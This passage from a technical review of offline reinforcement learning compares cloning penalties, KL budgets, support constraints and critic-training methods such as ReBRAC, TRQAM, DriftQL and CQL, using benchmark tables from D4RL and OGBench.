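which means w > 0.0101λ. With λ = 1, any w above about 0.01 grows, and as it grows the policy moves further from the reference, which speeds up the growth. Under a hard limit of 0.05 on the movement, w also grows from any positive starting value. It doubles about every 310 updates, compared with every 29 without a limit.

The example is extreme because a single record, unlike a complete trajectory, provides nothing else to keep the critic's estimates from rising. But Zhang and colleagues prove that a similar process can occur in general. If the critic generalises so that the current policy is never at a local maximum of its score, and if its estimates for recorded actions rise by enough in each round, its estimate for the policy's actions also rises in every round, even though the KL divergence stays within its threshold. They expect this mainly in states with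 little data, where the critic's slopes are steep.

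## When does the penalty help, and how strong should it be?

In controlled tests on fixed datasets, removing the penalty usually ruins the policy. The penalty's strength is hard to set because the best weight for one dataset can be hundreds of times the best weight for another.

### TD3+BC and ReBRAC

In 2021 Fujimoto and Gu reported that TD3+BC matched the best offline algorithms on D4RL while more than halving the computing time. TD3+BC became the usual baseline, and newer methods soon beat it. Many of these methods also used deeper networks or made other small changes, so it was hard to tell where the gains came from. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) added these changes to TD3+BC and called the result ReBRAC. ReBRAC has three hidden layers instead of two, layer normalisation in the critic, larger batches for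 the locomotion tasks, and a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99 for the mazes. It penalises squared distance in both the actor's objective and the critic's target, with a separate weight for each.

They then removed one change at a time and kept the rest. The table gives average D4RL scores over four training runs per dataset.

| Version | Locomotion | Mazes | Robot hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
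| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| No penalty on the actor | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| No penalty in the critic's target | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| One weight for both penalties | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| No layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| Two hidden layers | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| TD3+BC, weight tuned for each dataset | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| TD3+BC, original weight | 63.4 | 18.5 | 52.3 | 52.2 |

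Without the actor's penalty, the method learned almost nothing on most tasks, even though the critic still had layer normalisation and a penalty in its targets. The penalty in the critic's target made hardly any difference. Wu and colleagues had found it slightly helpful, and a difference of 0.7 points could easily be noise.

The penalty wasn't enough by itself either, since removing layer normalisation nearly halved the average score. This fits experiments by Yue and colleagues, in which layer normalisation kept values from diverging but policy constraints sometimes didn't.

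In the mazes, much of the gain came from the discount factor. ReBRAC scored 21.0 when γ was 0.99 instead of 0.999. A reward 1,000 steps away is discounted to 0.00004 of its value at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.37 at γ = 0.999. At the lower setting, the critic is probably almost flat far from the goal, so even a weak penalty would outweigh its slope and leave the actor cloning the data.

### How much the best weights differed

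ReBRAC and TD3+BC both divide the critic by its average size, so the penalty weights below apply to a normalised critic. Tarasov and colleagues found that the best weight for TD3+BC varied across the 18 locomotion datasets. Weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4 were each best on at least two datasets. The original setting of α = 2.5 corresponds to a weight of 0.4, which was best on four.

The label on a dataset is a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. Random data would seem to need a weaker penalty than expert data, because random actions cover more of the action range and leave more room for improvement. For ReBRAC, the best actor weight on expert data was 10 times the best weight on random data for the cheetah and 100 times for the hopper, but the two were equal for the walker. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, the best weight was instead lower on data from an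 expert policy (0.01) than on human demonstrations (0.1).

### Penalised gradients against weighted cloning

ReBRAC trains its actor and critic together, so changing the penalty also changes the critic. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* by first training critics without an actor, using IQL, a one-step critic of the behaviour policy, or a contrastive method for tasks with many goals. They then derived three policies from each critic, one by weighted cloning, one by following the critic's gradient with a cloning penalty, and one by best-of-N selection.

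The experiments varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately in eight environments, which took 15,488 runs. The strength of each method was tuned for every combination. The table averages over the amounts of data, and its scores are comparable only within a row.

| Environment and critic | Weighted cloning | Penalised gradient | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
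| Cheetah, exploratory data, IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen arm, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Maze with any goal, contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Maze with one goal, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper, medium data, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm seen through a camera, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The penalised gradient did about as well as weighted cloning or better in 15 of 16 settings, all but the camera-based arm. Its advantage was largest on exploratory data, which come from agents that sought variety rather than reward. These data contain few good actions to copy, but they cover many actions, which should make the critic's slope more reliable.

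Park and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. Weighted cloning mixes recorded actions, while the gradient can move somewhat beyond them. When the weights are steep, a few transitions can also dominate the training of weighted cloning, because a recorded action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². With 100,000 transitions from a maze, steep weights led to severe overfitting.

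The penalty weight also affected which data mattered most. In the maze with many goals, performance depended mainly on how much data the policy had when the penalty was strong, as one would expect of cloning, and on how much the critic had when it was weak. An intermediate weight performed well across the whole range of dataset sizes, even when the policy and critic each had only 100,000 transitions. Weighted cloning depended on the policy's data at every temperature.

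### States the recordings don't cover

A cloning penalty applies only in recorded states, so in a new state the actor has to generalise from the actions it learned elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Park and colleagues measured the squared distance between a policy's action and an expert's action in the training recordings, in held-out recordings, and in the states the policy visited when it ran. They then let IQL agents on six D4RL tasks continue training online.

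In many of the tasks, the error fell in the states the policy visited but stayed flat on both sets of recordings. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance. The paper concludes that offline methods may already choose actions about as well as they can in states like the recorded ones, and lose most of their performance in unfamiliar states. The measure is imperfect because a state can have several good actions. The agents also used weighted cloning, so the experiment doesn't directly show that policies trained with a penalised gradient have the same weakness.

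Changing the penalty weight can help only to a limited extent if unfamiliar states are the problem. Broader data helped more. Adding more noise to the expert that collected the data generally improved the trained policies, although it made the recorded actions worse.

Adjusting the action at run time also helped on many of the eight tasks they tried. After the policy chose an action, they moved it by a step along the critic's gradient. Their step sizes ranged from 0.0003 for the kitchen arm to 1 for the exploratory datasets. This wide range may help explain why such steps did so poorly for Zhou and colleagues, who tried no step size below 0.01.

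### Flow policies on OGBench

Researchers have recently compared different forms of penalty on flow policies. In *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, Li and Levine (2026) train a flow policy towards the same reweighted policy that Zhou and colleagues used for guidance. Their method, QAM, carries the critic's gradient back from the finished action through the frozen cloned flow. Ordinary backpropagation would go through the flow being trained, whose badly behaved derivatives could destabilise training.

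QAM uses one fixed β for each environment. TRQAM, the trust-region version by Dong and colleagues, adjusts β to meet a path-KL budget. They compared both with Flow Q-Learning on 50 OGBench tasks. All methods started from the same cloned flow policy and trained offline for a million steps, with eight seeds. For the older methods, they used the best settings from an earlier search that took about 32,000 GPU-hours. The table gives success rates in percent, with the chosen strength in brackets. A larger λ means a tighter constraint, while a larger 1/β or budget means a looser one.

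| Environment | Flow Q-Learning (λ) | QAM (1/β) | TRQAM (KL budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 38 (3) | 62 (10) | 89 (1.0) |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 2 (3) | 29 (3) | 41 (0.5) |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 74 (30) | 64 (3) | 84 (0.5) |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2 (30) | 4 (3) | 36 (0.5) |
| Scene with several objects | 70 (300) | 64 (1) | 79 (0.5) |
| Puzzle with 9 buttons | 25 (300) | 15 (3) | 100 (2.0) |
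| Puzzle with 16 buttons | 9 (1) | 1 (30) | 99 (4.0) |
| Two cubes | 44 (300) | 71 (1) | 81 (0.5) |
| Three cubes | 7 (30) | 19 (3) | 50 (0.5) |
| Four cubes | 9 (100) | 18 (1) | 19 (1.0) |
| All 50 tasks | 28 | 35 | 68 |

*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the other methods reached 46% overall, and that a later variant, which penalizes the critic's values and uses a gradient that takes less compute, reached 75%. The most informative comparison is between QAM and TRQAM, which differ mainly in whether β is fixed or adjusted.

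A budget lets the designer know how far the policy will move. On small two-dimensional test problems, QAM's path KL stayed almost flat as 1/β rose from 0.1 to 1. At 1/β = 3 it was 1.15 on one problem and 0.76 on another, and at 1/β = 10 it was 3.38 and 2.95. On OGBench, TRQAM's path KL differed from its budget of 0.5 by 5% on average.

Dong and colleagues then varied the budget from 0.5 to 4 on one task from each environment. Success changed smoothly with the budget. The tightest budgets were best for the humanoid and the cubes, while success on the 16-button puzzle kept improving up to the loosest budget. Using 0.5 everywhere lowered average success from 68% to 63%. Most of the drop came from the 16-button puzzle, where success fell from 99% to 62%.

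They attribute the exception to the puzzle's much larger number of states. The recorded behaviour may also explain it. The recordings show a robot handling objects without working towards the test goals. If it reached for each of 16 buttons equally often, a policy that always reached for the correct one would have a KL divergence of log 16, or 2.8, from the recorded behaviour. The divergence would be 2.2 with nine buttons and 0.7 with two cubes. The chosen budgets of 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5 rank the tasks in the same order. The comparison is rough, because in most states the arm is already on its way to some object. But it shows why a broad dataset can call for a loose KL constraint even when it contains every useful action, since the policy has to drop most of what the behaviour policy did.

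Flow Q-Learning and QAM also did best on this puzzle with the loosest setting they used in any environment, but they still almost always failed, so a loose constraint is not sufficient. In six of the ten environments, the selected budget was 0.5, the lowest in the search, so an even tighter one might have been better for some of them.

A tighter constraint worked better on human demonstrations. Robomimic contains robot-arm demonstrations recorded by people of varying skill. On three of its tasks, the best budgets were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. On two of these tasks, QAM collapsed at most of its settings, even though it limited the size of its gradients. On one of them, its training loss rose above 10²⁰ and its success rate fell from over 80% to near zero. TRQAM remained stable at all six budgets from 0.01 to 1.5.

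### What the best weight depends on

A small calculation helps to connect these results. Suppose the true value near a recorded action has a slope with length G and curves downwards at a rate K in every direction. The critic's slope equals the true slope plus a random error that averages zero, and S is the variance of that error summed over all action coordinates. With the squared-distance penalty, the action moves by the critic's slope divided by 2λ. The average gain in true value is

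G²/(2λ) − K(G² + S)/(8λ²)

which is largest when

λ = (K/2) × (1 + S/G²)

In the earlier one-state example, K is 2 and the critic's slope is exact at the starting point, so the best λ is 1, as the table there showed. The recordings don't give K, G or S directly, but the formula indicates how each property of a problem should affect the weight.

By the formula, λ has to grow in proportion to the rewards, which is why TD3+BC divides the critic by its average size. Even after that division, the best weights for TD3+BC differed by a factor of 400, so reward scale can't fully explain the spread. Some of the rest may come from differences in how steep the critic is relative to its average size.

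**Quality of the data.** If the recorded actions are nearly optimal, G is close to zero and the best λ becomes very large. Cloning then works best, because any step away from the recorded actions mostly follows errors in the learned value function. When the recorded actions are poor, the true value function has a larger slope to follow. This is consistent with the small budgets for human demonstrations and the strong results of penalised gradients on exploratory data.

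**Breadth of the data.** Varied actions constrain the critic's slope in more directions, which lowers S and allows a weaker penalty. Yao and colleagues found the same contrast between broad and narrow data in the guidance weights they tested at run time. Breadth and quality often affect the penalty in the same direction, since random data are both broad and poor and expert data are narrow and good, so the D4RL comparisons can't separate their effects.

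Dong and colleagues reduced the number of critics from ten to two, which should make the value estimates less accurate. Averaged over one task per environment, QAM's success fell from 37% to 30% and TRQAM's from 73% to 69%, so a budget seems to reduce the harm. They used the same constraint strengths with both numbers of critics, so the experiment does not show how much tighter the best constraint becomes when the critic gets worse.

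**Action dimension.** S is a sum over coordinates, so the best λ can grow with their number. If G is 1 and the error in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.3, the best λ is 0.8K for seven coordinates and 2.1K for 35. This assumes that the extra coordinates add no useful slope, but in an action chunk they probably add some. The evidence that more coordinates need a stronger penalty is mixed. When Tarasov and colleagues trained ReBRAC from camera images, the best actor weight was 1.0, the largest value tried, on all five humanoid datasets, but on only one of ten datasets for the walker and cheetah, which have far fewer joints. However, cloning did at least as well as ReBRAC on every humanoid dataset, so the critic may have been too poor to use.

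On OGBench, an action has 8 numbers for the four-legged robot and 21 for the humanoid, and an action chunk in the arm tasks has 25. The best budgets show no clear trend with action size. Best-of-N with an IQL critic reached 93% for the humanoid in the medium maze, beating all three methods in the OGBench table, but only 9% in the two-cube task.

A fixed KL budget already allows less shift per coordinate as actions gain more coordinates. For Gaussians with the same fixed standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.5 allows one coordinate to shift by one standard deviation, or 25 coordinates to shift by 0.2 standard deviations each.

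### Choosing the weight without an online trial

Most of these scores depend on trial runs in the simulator. Tarasov and colleagues estimated how much this matters by picking several settings at random from their search, testing all of them in the simulator, and keeping the best. The table shows the expected score for different numbers of settings.

| Tasks and method | 1 setting | 2 settings | 5 settings | 10 settings |
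|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, TD3+BC | 49.8 | 61.0 | 67.8 | – |
| Locomotion, IQL | 65.0 | 69.9 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| Locomotion, ReBRAC | 62.0 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Mazes, TD3+BC | 6.9 | 10.7 | 15.5 | – |
| Mazes, IQL | 29.8 | 38.0 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| Mazes, ReBRAC | 67.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Robot hand, TD3+BC | 23.6 | 34.6 | 46.4 | – |
| Robot hand, IQL | 53.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand, ReBRAC | 44.1 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

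IQL beat ReBRAC on locomotion and the robot hand when each method could try only one setting, but ReBRAC led in every domain when each could try five. A ranking of offline methods can therefore depend on how many settings each one was allowed to try. ReBRAC's good single-setting results in the mazes somewhat overstate its performance, because its search there covered only actor weights from 0.0005 to 0.003, and someone without prior experience of these tasks would not know to start in that range.

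The critic's estimates can't be used to choose the weight instead. In the one-state example, the estimate kept rising as λ fell, even after the true value had started to drop, so selecting the weight with the highest estimated return would pick the weakest penalty. A new critic trained on separate recordings, like those of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, might do better, but it would be least reliable for the weakest penalties, which let the policy move furthest from the data.

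Fujimoto and Gu argued that tuning by trial runs defeats the purpose of offline learning, so a method should have as few adjustable parts as possible. But using a default weight lowered performance in the ReBRAC experiments, where TD3+BC scored 52.2 with its original weight and 58.3 after tuning for each dataset. Using a single budget of 0.5 lowered TRQAM's performance on OGBench by five percentage points, although its designers could only know that 0.5 was a good default after running the sweep.

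Another option is to tune the weight on one task and reuse it on a related one, perhaps tuning in a simulator before moving to a real robot. Dong and colleagues chose each budget using two of an environment's five tasks and applied it to all five. Their results suggest that budgets transfer between similar tasks, but the reported averages include the two tuning tasks, and they also considered the online phase of training when choosing the budgets.

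Even with a well-chosen weight, it is unclear when to stop training. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of offline-trained policies, including their own, varied widely between evaluations near the end of training, and between episodes with the same policy. TD3 trained online did not vary this way. A researcher who has only the recorded data can't test checkpoints in a simulator to find a good one, so they have to deploy whichever policy training ends with.

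## When is staying near the recorded actions the wrong constraint?

A proximal penalty pulls the chosen action toward the recorded one, and its weight changes only the strength of that pull. If the recorded action is poor, or is one of two good actions with an obstacle between them, every weight is a compromise. The penalty doesn't apply in states that are missing from the data.

### Poor recordings

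*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that, even with an exact critic, a penalty for leaving the recorded actions makes the trained policy strictly worse than the best one if the recorded action isn't optimal and the critic's weight is finite.

The paper's test problem has two action coordinates, a true value of −(x² + y²), and recorded actions scattered around (2, 2). With an exact critic and a squared-distance penalty of weight λ, the policy settles at λ/(1 + λ) times (2, 2). When λ = 1, that is (1, 1), which has a value of −2, compared with −8 for the average recorded action and 0 for the optimum at (0, 0). When λ = 0.1, it is about (0.18, 0.18), with a value of −0.07. The penalty therefore limits performance most when the critic is unreliable enough to require a large λ. In the experiment, policies trained with three kinds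 of cloning term all stopped between the data and the optimum.

The proposed repair, PAR, sometimes replaces the recorded action in the cloning term with an action from a slowly updated copy of the policy. It picks whichever of the two lies in a direction from the current action that is closer to the critic's gradient. Suppose the policy has settled at (1, 1), where the gradient is (−2, −2). The recorded action (2, 2) lies in the opposite direction. If the copy currently outputs (1, 0.9), its direction agrees better with the gradient, so it becomes the target. For such samples, the penalty acts as a trust region around a reference that moves with the policy, instead of anchoring the policy to the recorded action. This lets the policy pass the ceiling, but it also allows drift.

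PAR limits the drift by multiplying the pull towards a substituted action by a weight that shrinks when the critic's score for that action is far from the usual scores in that state. In the paper, PAR was added to TD3+BC halfway through training. The table gives average D4RL scores for the cheetah, hopper and walker. "Replay" data are everything a partly trained agent stored while learning.

| Version | Medium and expert | Medium | Replay | All nine |
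|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 99.6 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 75.3 |
| Dropping recorded actions that oppose the gradient | 101.5 | 66.1 | 68.7 | 78.7 |
| Replacement without the weight | 81.4 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| Full PAR | 106.1 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 87.7 |

Without the weight, replacing recorded actions helped on replay data, which contain many poor actions, but seriously hurt performance on the mixture with expert data. It isn't obvious why the weight helps so much, because it weakens the pull towards a suspicious substitute without restoring the pull towards the recorded action.

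Two hopper datasets account for about three quarters of PAR's total gain, with scores rising from 59.3 to 101.8 and from 60.9 to 101.4. TD3+BC ran with its original settings, and Tarasov and colleagues had gained about eight points on a larger set of locomotion data just by tuning the penalty for each dataset, so PAR may work partly by weakening a penalty that was too strong. In the mazes, PAR raised TD3+BC's average score only from 0.2 to 2.0, but it raised IQL's from 57.1 to 70.8.

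### Two good actions and a bad average

Squared distance is also a poor constraint when people solved a task in more than one way. In the mug example, half the demonstrated reaches are at −1 and half at 1, so the average squared distance from an action a to them is a² + 1, which is smallest at 0, where the arm hits the mug. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of imitation for autonomous driving, notes that a real network may instead settle on one of the modes. Which one it settles on then depends on chance during training.

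Even an exact critic may not help. Suppose the true value is a², so that either reach is worth 1 and hitting the mug is worth 0. The penalised objective is

a² − λ(a² + 1) = (1 − λ)a² − λ

If λ is above 1, the best action is 0, and the arm hits the mug even though the critic correctly assigns higher values to other actions. If λ is below 1, the objective keeps rising up to the limits of the action range, so the penalty doesn't keep the action away from them. No value of λ makes the policy both stay near one of the two demonstrated reaches and improve on it.

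Sampling a reference action from a cloned policy and allowing a small shift around it avoids choosing the average of the recorded actions. But *RAMAC* (2025) argues that such methods cover multiple modes poorly and have a geometric weakness even with one mode. For example, a reference action at the edge of the recorded region can move out of it by the full allowed distance.

### Penalties on a set of candidates

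Flow Q-Learning gives every noise vector its own reference action, which requires a cloned flow policy. Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Q-Learning*, avoid the second network. Their method, DriftQL, generates 32 candidate actions for each recorded state from different noise vectors, in one step each. The recorded action attracts every candidate, and the candidates repel one another. For each candidate the two forces add up to a simple rule:

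movement = recorded action − weighted average of the other candidates

Nearby candidates have the largest weights in the average. Training regresses each candidate towards its moved position while also following the critic's gradient.

The repulsion keeps the candidates from collapsing onto one action, but the rule alone doesn't keep them at the demonstrated reaches. Suppose half the candidates are at −1 and half at 1. For a candidate at 1, if only its close neighbours count, the weighted average is 1. The recorded action is 1 half the time, giving no movement, and −1 half the time, giving a movement of −2, so on average the candidate moves towards the mug. If all candidates count equally, the weighted average is about 0 and the average movement is zero, but it would also be zero for any other set of candidates centred on 0. Apart from the clipping of actions to their limits, the recorded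 actions affect the average movement only through their mean, as in TD3+BC, so the critic has to keep the candidates at the demonstrated reaches.

Houssaini and colleagues support this reading with a stress test that multiplied the attraction by factors from 0.01 to 50. Without a critic, the candidates spread far apart at factors of 0.2 and below, but with a critic, their final spread barely changed over the whole range. They conclude that the critic supplies the missing constraint. This is reassuring where the critic is accurate near the candidates, which offline learning often can't guarantee.

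In a test with four clusters of recorded actions, two of them tied for the highest reward, DriftQL concentrated its samples on those two, while Flow Q-Learning left samples scattered between clusters. Across 50 OGBench tasks, DriftQL succeeded in 54% of attempts, compared with 44% for Flow Q-Learning and 31% for ReBRAC. On D4RL, ReBRAC scored 76 and DriftQL 72. When Houssaini and colleagues replaced between 20% and 40% of the recorded actions with random ones on two tasks, DriftQL was the best method at every noise level on a cube task, but only at the highest level in a maze. The penalty weight still needed tuning, and on the large maze, too small a weight made performance collapse late in training.

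In *CoDrift*, Ni, Mei and Xu (2026) argue that the weak point is having only one recorded action per state, which gives a noisy estimate of where candidates should go. They add a second pair of forces that pools recorded actions from all the states in a training batch, so a candidate can be drawn mainly to the recorded actions closest to it. For example, if the batch contains actions at −1 and 1, the weights are exp(−distance/0.2) and the candidate is at 0.8, the action at 1 gets over 99.9% of the weight. The drawback is that the pooled force ignores the state, so it can attract a candidate to an action that was common in other states but is wrong in this one.

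The table gives success rates in percent on four groups of OGBench tasks. The Flow Q-Learning results in both papers come from the same earlier study.

| Tasks | Flow Q-Learning | DriftQL | CoDrift without pooling | CoDrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 79 | 92 | 77 | 84 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 58 | 62 | 77 | 83 |
| One cube | 96 | 94 | 86 | 92 |
| Puzzle with 9 buttons | 30 | 35 | 74 | 82 |

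Pooling added 6 to 8 points in every row. But DriftQL and CoDrift without pooling use nearly the same penalty, and their scores differ by 39 points on the puzzle and by 15 in the opposite direction in the large maze. Other choices evidently matter more. One may be the critic's targets, for which DriftQL uses the lower of two critics' estimates and CoDrift uses their average. On the 68 tasks that don't use camera images, Ni and colleagues report that CoDrift had the best average rank of twelve methods, 2.54 against 3.08 for Flow Q-Learning, though it did worse in D4RL's mazes (73 against 84).

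### How often an action occurs, and whether it occurs at all

As Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2019, a penalty on the distance between distributions also discourages a policy from taking a good action much more often than the demonstrators did. If the behaviour policy is close to uniform, a policy that has to match it will behave randomly, even when the data are good enough to learn the task. They proposed constraining only the support, so that the policy never takes an action whose probability under the behaviour policy is below a threshold ε but can choose freely among the remaining actions.

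Suppose 90% of demonstrators reached around the left of the mug and 10% around the right, and the critic scores left at 0.5 and right at 0.6. The KL-penalised policy with β = 0.1 multiplies the recorded frequencies by exp(Q/β) and goes right only 23% of the time. A support-constrained policy with the same β weights the two directions by exp(Q/β) alone and goes right 73% of the time. Lowering β to 0.02 would make the KL-penalised policy go right 94% of the time, but would also make it five times as sensitive to errors in the scores.

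*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes how to get the second behaviour from weighted cloning by dividing each recorded action's weight by its probability under the behaviour policy. An action that appears once in a thousand records then has its weight multiplied by a thousand. The critic has probably learned least about these rare actions, and the larger weight makes any overestimate of their value more damaging.

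Kumar and colleagues proved a bound that describes the trade-off:

loss in return ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × ( C × critic error + shortfall × (1 − γ)/γ )

C measures how far the allowed policies can take the agent from the recorded states, and the shortfall is how much value the restriction can lose in one backup. The critic error is the largest error an allowed policy could encounter, averaged over the recorded states. Raising ε lowers C and increases the shortfall. The bound is only a qualitative guide. For a support constraint, the upper limit on C contains a factor of 1 + γ(1 − ε)/((1 − γ)f), where f is the frequency of the least visited reachable state. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and f = 0.001, this factor is about 94,000.

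Their method, BEAR, couldn't enforce the support constraint exactly. Instead, it limits the MMD between the two policies, computed from only four or five sampled actions. In their simulations, MMD computed from so few samples depended mostly on the support and little on the frequencies. On medium-quality data for the hopper and the walker, this beat a KL constraint, and four samples did better than ten. These results are weak evidence for support constraints in particular, since Wu and colleagues later found that BEAR's recommended threshold was almost never met and that no divergence was consistently better. Many newer methods still approximate the support constraint with a distance penalty, as *LASER* (2026) notes.

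The support constraint's advantage is clearer in exact calculations. *DexDICE* (2026) compares the two kinds of constraint in a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe zones. Over a wide range of settings, the support constraint kept returns high and safety costs low, while the distribution constraint did worse when the reference data were suboptimal. But the calculation uses no function approximation, so it leaves out the errors that make rare actions risky.

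*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the support constraint the least restrictive in general use, because actions outside the support can't be evaluated reliably. It contrasts this constraint with methods such as IQL, which use only recorded actions and can't generalise beyond the dataset.

### Measuring the conflict with the data

To test how much the critic's gradient conflicts with fitting the data, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, took a single training step to raise the critic's score and measured how much this increased the loss for fitting the recorded actions. On four D4RL datasets, the loss went up every time for the methods that followed the gradient.

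Measuring how closely a policy fits the recorded actions doesn't distinguish good departures from bad ones. Once a policy fits the data as well as it can, any change makes the fit worse, even if it leads to better actions.

Their alternative, SPAR, freezes a cloned policy and trains a second network to correct its actions. SPAR samples several corrections, scores them with a set of critics, and trains the second network to imitate them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Each score is the critics' average minus a multiple of their disagreement. No critic gradient reaches the policy. The robot uses a correction only if the predicted improvement exceeds 1%.

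The geometric argument is that averaging two points on a smooth curved surface gives a point within κd²/8 of the surface, where κ is the curvature and d is the distance between the points. For κ = 1 and d = 0.2, that bound is 0.005, whereas a gradient step of length 0.2 can end nearly 0.2 from the surface. The argument holds only if the surface is connected. If the sampled corrections belong to two separate clusters, their average can fall between the clusters, as in the mug example.

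On data for a robot hand turning a pen, a step of this kind increased the fitting loss by 0.000016, compared with 0.0045 for a version of SPAR that followed the gradient directly with a single correction per state. Another gradient-based version, which adjusts the input to a generative model, increased the loss only four times as much as this step did.

On the same pen data, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the final actions lay from their nearest recorded neighbours, as a multiple of the typical distance within the data. The multiple was 0.98 for SPAR and 6.32 for the second gradient-based version. Their best scores were 76.2 and 74.1, with a standard deviation of 3.5 for SPAR, so the much larger distance lowered the score little or not at all. In a large maze, SPAR did clearly better, scoring 71.0 against at most 35.0 for the gradient-based version.

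The version with a single correction per state did best on the broad replay data, scoring 101.9 on the hopper against 70.4 for the sampling version. On the mixture of medium and expert data, it fell to 1.1 on the hopper and 0.0 on the walker, while the sampling version reached 108.7 and 113.4. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to averaging over several kinds of action. But the frozen policy that the single-correction version started from also outputs one action per state, and it scored 109.7 on the walker without any correction. Averaging therefore can't easily explain the whole drop, and following the critic's gradient probably contributed.

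### States nobody recorded

All these constraints compare actions in recorded states. If a policy has a 1% chance of entering an unfamiliar state at each step, about 63% of 100-step attempts will enter one at least once. Park and colleagues found that a policy's errors in the states it visits are the best predictor of its performance.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, write that an agent can reach states outside its training data because the policy takes an out-of-distribution (OOD) action, the environment is random, or something outside the task disturbs the agent, such as a gust of wind. They trained TD3+BC on mixed medium and expert data for the cheetah and compared 50,000 states the policy visited with 50,000 recorded ones. The policy often left the recorded region and reached states of extremely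 low value, even though its training had penalised distance from the recorded actions.

Their method, SCAS, trains the policy to find its way back. It first fits a model M that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Then it takes a recorded pair of successive states s and s′, adds a little noise to s, and minimises

exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))) × ‖M(s + noise, π(s + noise)) − s′‖²

When a robot arm is nudged slightly off its path, the policy learns to choose an action that brings it to the next recorded state. The exponential weight in the loss favors transitions to valuable states. Without noise, the same loss also keeps the policy's actions within the support in theory, and in the tests it prevented the critic's values from diverging.

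Using the same settings on every dataset, SCAS totalled 810.1 on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, against 698.5 for TD3+BC. The entire advantage came from the four hopper datasets, and SCAS was about 7 points behind on the other eight combined. Mao and colleagues also added random noise to the actions for up to 40 steps per test episode. On four datasets, SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC and two other methods, and its score dropped less. It still did well on most tasks when they removed the critic's gradient from the actor's objective.

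The correction relies on the model being right at states and actions that differ from its training data, and the policy's update uses the model's derivative there. Small noise keeps those states and actions close to the recorded ones, but then the policy practises recovering only from small disturbances.

More recent work tests larger departures. *RAD* (2025) removed every trajectory that entered one corner of a maze, then started the agent there. A planner that retrieves promising recorded states and aims for them was more robust than its baselines. Changing the type of policy seems to help much less. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) trained policies on medium-quality cheetah data and measured their squared error against an expert's actions in the expert's states, most of which were unlike the training states. The error was 0.458 for its flow policy and 0.462 for a diffusion policy.

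Another approach is to fill in the missing states. Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, create synthetic data by interpolating between neighbouring recorded states, and report better results than earlier methods on small datasets. Interpolation can fill gaps between recorded states, but a robot knocked well off its path may end up in a state that isn't between any of them.

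## Can the critic itself be trained to give safer gradients?

Several methods change how the critic is trained so that following its gradient leads back to the data, or at least not far from it, whereas a proximal penalty leaves the critic unchanged.

### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty on values to the critic's loss. Their method, CQL, minimises

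α × ( average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ) + ½ × TD loss

The first part lowers the critic's scores for the policy's actions and raises them for the recorded ones. The version tested on robots replaces the average score over the policy's actions with log Σ exp(Q), a smooth maximum over all actions, estimated by sampling.

The penalty acts on values, but it also tilts the critic. In the one-state example, the critic is a straight line with a slope of 0.8, and the recorded actions have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0067. If the policy takes the action a, minimising the CQL loss gives the line a slope of

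0.8 − α(a − 0.1)/0.0067

The slope falls as the policy drifts further. With α = 0.0133, it reaches zero at 0.5 and is negative beyond that, so the actor settles at 0.5 without a penalty of its own. For any α, the actor settles at a distance of gσ²/α from the data, where g is the original slope and σ² is the variance of the recorded actions. The KL penalty on bell curves gave the same formula, and the penalty strength α is just as hard to choose here. With α = 0.006, the action drifts to 0.99, where the true value is about 0.01.

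Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL amounts to a penalty on the policy. When the critic is a table rather than a neural network, CQL lowers the policy's estimated value in each state by α times the average of (π/behaviour policy − 1) over the policy's actions, plus the discounted reductions from later states. The reduction is zero for a policy that copies the recorded behaviour, and 99α, before later states are added, for one that always takes an action the behaviour policy took 1% of the time. They also prove that a large enough α makes the policy's estimated value lower than its true value and exaggerates the gap between recorded actions and the actions the critic rates highest, so the critic's gradient becomes safer but not more accurate.

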